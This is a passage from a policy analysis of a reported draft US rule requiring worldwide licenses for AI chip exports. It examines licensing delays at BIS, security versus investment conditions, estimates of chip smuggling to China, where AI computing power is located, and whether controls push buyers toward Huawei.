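| Semiconductor Industry Association | First half of 2025 | 76 days on average | Members' chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK |
| CSIS survey | Early 2026 | More than 180 days on average for 56% of respondents | 31 exporters, mostly large companies |

The CSIS researchers distributed their survey through industry associations and acknowledge that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Many respondents also sell to China, where reviews are more sensitive. The median was 210 days for companies that listed China as a main market and 135 days for the others, of which there were only seven. The US-China Business Council (2026) found in its own survey that 56% of companies had waited one to three months for comparable licenses before this administration.

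The 76-day figure for allies is also an imperfect guide to the draft. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. Those cases are unusual, and an ordinary German order might be easier to approve.

Waiting for a license matters more for AI chips than for most goods because chips become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, the best chips on sale improve by about 6% in 62 days and 20% in 180 days, so a buyer who waits half a year falls noticeably behind a competitor who did not need a license.

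#### Staff and workload

BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024, according to federal personnel data in the Bloomberg investigation. At least 15 licensing officers had left, and only two of the 12 most senior posts in the licensing and rulemaking unit were held by the same person as at the start of 2025. BIS received a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement.

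The investigation also reports that Under Secretary Kessler insisted on being able to review and block nearly every license, a level of involvement his predecessors rarely had. The person familiar with BIS denied that tighter control had caused a backlog and attributed the fall in processed licenses partly to the shutdown and to a 15% drop in applications.

Large data centers are among the most difficult cases, and more of them would have needed decisions from the same few senior officials. The number of additional submissions might have been manageable. BIS expected the Diffusion Rule to add about 800, less than 3% of the applications it processed in 2025. The draft would probably have added more because it had no reported exemption for allies.

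BIS also had little recent experience of inspecting buyers in advance. It completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2025, covering all kinds of goods, but only 54 of them before shipment. The draft would reportedly have required preclearance for every order above 1,000 GB300s, and could have required site visits for some. Without more staff, officials would have had to delay projects or rely on documents the buyers supplied.

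The BIS Licensing Efficiency Act, a 2026 bill by Democrat Gregory Meeks and Republican Darrell Issa, would have the U.S. Congress find that long waits for licenses "can lead to the loss of business to foreign companies". The bill and the processing figures show that the draft would have added work when licensing was already slow. Case-by-case licensing isn't necessarily slow, however, since BIS needed only 38 days in 2023.

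### Security conditions or investment conditions

Security conditions are clearly connected to the purpose of export controls. If a data center has to keep records of its chips and let inspectors in, its owner will find it harder to send chips to China. The Diffusion Rule set such conditions for validated end users (VEUs), and the draft would reportedly have added inspections and government assurances for some buyers.

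These conditions would burden the buyer with more than the cost of guards and cybersecurity. Fudan University researchers argue that a cloud company might have to choose between losing its chip supply and giving US officials confidential information about its customers. They also describe foreign inspections as a challenge to the host country's sovereignty. Their account goes further than the press reports, for example by assuming that officials would examine operating logs. Even so, governments that want independence from foreign technology would have had reason to worry. Capacity points out that many countries planned their "sovereign AI" projects around Nvidia chips, so they would have needed Washington's permission to build systems meant to reduce their dependence on it.

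The argument for investment conditions is that other countries badly want American AI chips, which gives the United States leverage. Buyers already spend large sums on AI infrastructure, and directing some of that money to the United States would help pay for American data centers and power supplies. When Jenner & Block discussed possible replacements for the Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also expected limits on chips to give the United States leverage in trade negotiations.

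Investment in the United States could also have a security benefit. If a foreign buyer built a data center in its own country and matched the full cost with a similar one in Texas, at least half of the new computing power would be in the United States. This resembles the Diffusion Rule's requirement that American universal VEUs keep half of their computing power in the United States. But the benefit would disappear if the buyer could count an office building, or a data center it had already planned, as its matching investment.

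Investment in the United States does much less to prevent smuggling. BIS cannot learn from a Gulf fund's stake in a Texas data center whether the chips in Riyadh are still there. A government with large American assets may be more careful not to offend Washington, but that does not deter a smuggler who has bribed a warehouse manager and has no such assets to lose.

Khan worried that the administration intended to use the controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, also worried that chip licenses could become part of trade bargaining. The draft gave some grounds for this concern, because if officials could approve a chip order in exchange for investment, they might accept weaker security from a generous investor or delay a safe order to win a concession on tariffs.

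There is no public evidence that BIS planned to use the draft in this way. But the UAE agreement shows how hard it is to rule out improper influence once investment affects access to chips. In her July letter, Warren criticized BIS for giving the Emirati company G42 access to advanced chips without a license. She noted that Emirati officials and entities had earlier invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Trump family cryptocurrency ventures. The letter gives no evidence that those investments influenced BIS. BIS describes the Gulf agreements as allowing "key military allies" to buy advanced chips under strong security conditions, but it has not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot check that description.

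A fixed investment formula would have limited this kind of bargaining, because officials could not have raised the required investment for one country and lowered it for another, but the press reports mention no formula. A buyer might also have challenged a matching-investment requirement in court under the ban on license fees, although the money would not have gone to the government.

### Whether worldwide licensing would reduce smuggling

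A worldwide license requirement could reduce smuggling by making large buyers identify themselves and explain their plans before they receive chips. The effect would depend on the scale and methods of the smuggling.

#### Estimates of the number of chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The researchers extrapolated from known cases, so the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

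Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total computing power of chips diverted to China through the end of 2025 in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. The researchers reduce this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scale it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

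The second method draws on journalists' interviews with dealers in smuggled chips in China. The researchers multiply the estimated number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells, then add an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two methods, they estimate 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power.

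| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as reported by Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates partly depend on one another. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, built its figure on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of dealers. In Epoch AI's other method, two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion. One is the criminal case against people linked to the server maker Supermicro. The other is Megaspeed, where the evidence is a gap between the number of chips it imported and the number Nvidia found in its data centers. The assumption that a quarter of cases are discovered draws on research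 into tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody knows the rate for chips.

Trade records provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would pay for about 100,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is unusually large.

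C4ADS could document much less. It traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million and found another 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions. It considers these totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the records. Smuggling on the scale of hundreds of thousands of H100s is therefore likely, but the exact figure depends mostly on assumptions about what investigators have missed.

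#### Whether a license requirement would have stopped it

The Supermicro case is the best argument for licensing. Prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the company, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the main buyer could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. An official who examined the buyer before shipment might have noticed this. Epoch AI estimates the computing power involved at about 141,000 H100s, almost three times the Diffusion Rule's standard allocation for a country, so the buyer could not have used the small-order exception.

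Licensing would have worked less well against small dealers. One dealer told reporters that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Under the Diffusion Rule, a front company could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year by signing a false certification, and a smuggler could have set up several such companies. Anthropic therefore wanted BIS to lower this limit. Nvidia mocked Anthropic for telling "tall tales" about smuggling, but the indictments since then have made Nvidia's position harder to defend. The draft rule reportedly required software to stop chips from forming clusters. If smugglers could not remove this software, it might have made small orders less useful to them.

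Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling for 2025 is about three times its estimate for 2024. Some of the increase came while BIS was declining to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and Warren says the lack of a replacement created loopholes. But more powerful chips also became available, and the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers. The estimates therefore cannot show how much smuggling the Diffusion Rule would have prevented.

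They also leave out computing power that Chinese companies legally rent abroad, which may be just as important. In early 2025, Harithas expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. By Soliman's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that could power about 314,000 GB300s if ByteDance used all of it for AI. Catching every smuggler would not affect such a lease, so a rule on chip purchases also needs conditions on who may rent the chips.

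### Whether frontier computing would stay in trusted countries

The Diffusion Rule was also meant to keep the largest AI clusters in the United States and allied countries. Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND saw it as an attempt to use the American lead in chips to build a US-led AI ecosystem with common security standards. Harithas expected the rule to push data center owners in Tier 2 countries to lease their buildings to American cloud companies, since those companies could get chips more easily. The cloud companies' customers would then find it costly to leave.

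Most AI computing stayed in the United States even though BIS never enforced the caps. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These figures weaken the argument that the United States urgently needed caps to keep its lead.

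Harithas cites forecasts that Malaysia's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. A country with a small share of the world's computing power can still host a cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and supporters of the Diffusion Rule worried more about such a cluster than about the overall American share.

### Whether controls push buyers to Huawei

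Chip companies argued that a worldwide license system would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that the Diffusion Rule would encourage buyers to accept less advanced alternatives and pointed to the foreign expansion of Alibaba and Huawei. The same argument applied to the draft, which would have required licenses for allied buyers who had never needed them.

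The argument holds in the short term only if Chinese companies have chips to sell. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Export controls limit its access to that memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap.

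Huawei also has plenty of customers at home. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a forecast that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026, with domestic suppliers covering about half of it. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, performs somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200, which would be good enough for many buyers, but it is in short supply.

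By a rough calculation, Huawei could export enough chips to win a few politically important contracts, but not enough to replace Nvidia across Tier 2. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which puts the total at about 22 million. If Nvidia produces another 22 million in 2026, Huawei would produce less than 880,000. Exporting a tenth of those would supply fewer than two countries with the Diffusion Rule's standard allocation.

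Harithas did not expect Huawei to fill the gap quickly. His longer-term worry, which is harder to measure, was that countries such as India and the Gulf states would develop simpler chips together, and that developers would build on free Chinese AI models, which need no permission from Washington. A license system could encourage this even if BIS approved every application, because buyers would have to plan for a possible refusal later. Under the draft, France and Japan would have had that concern as well as India, and they would have had no published cap to plan around.
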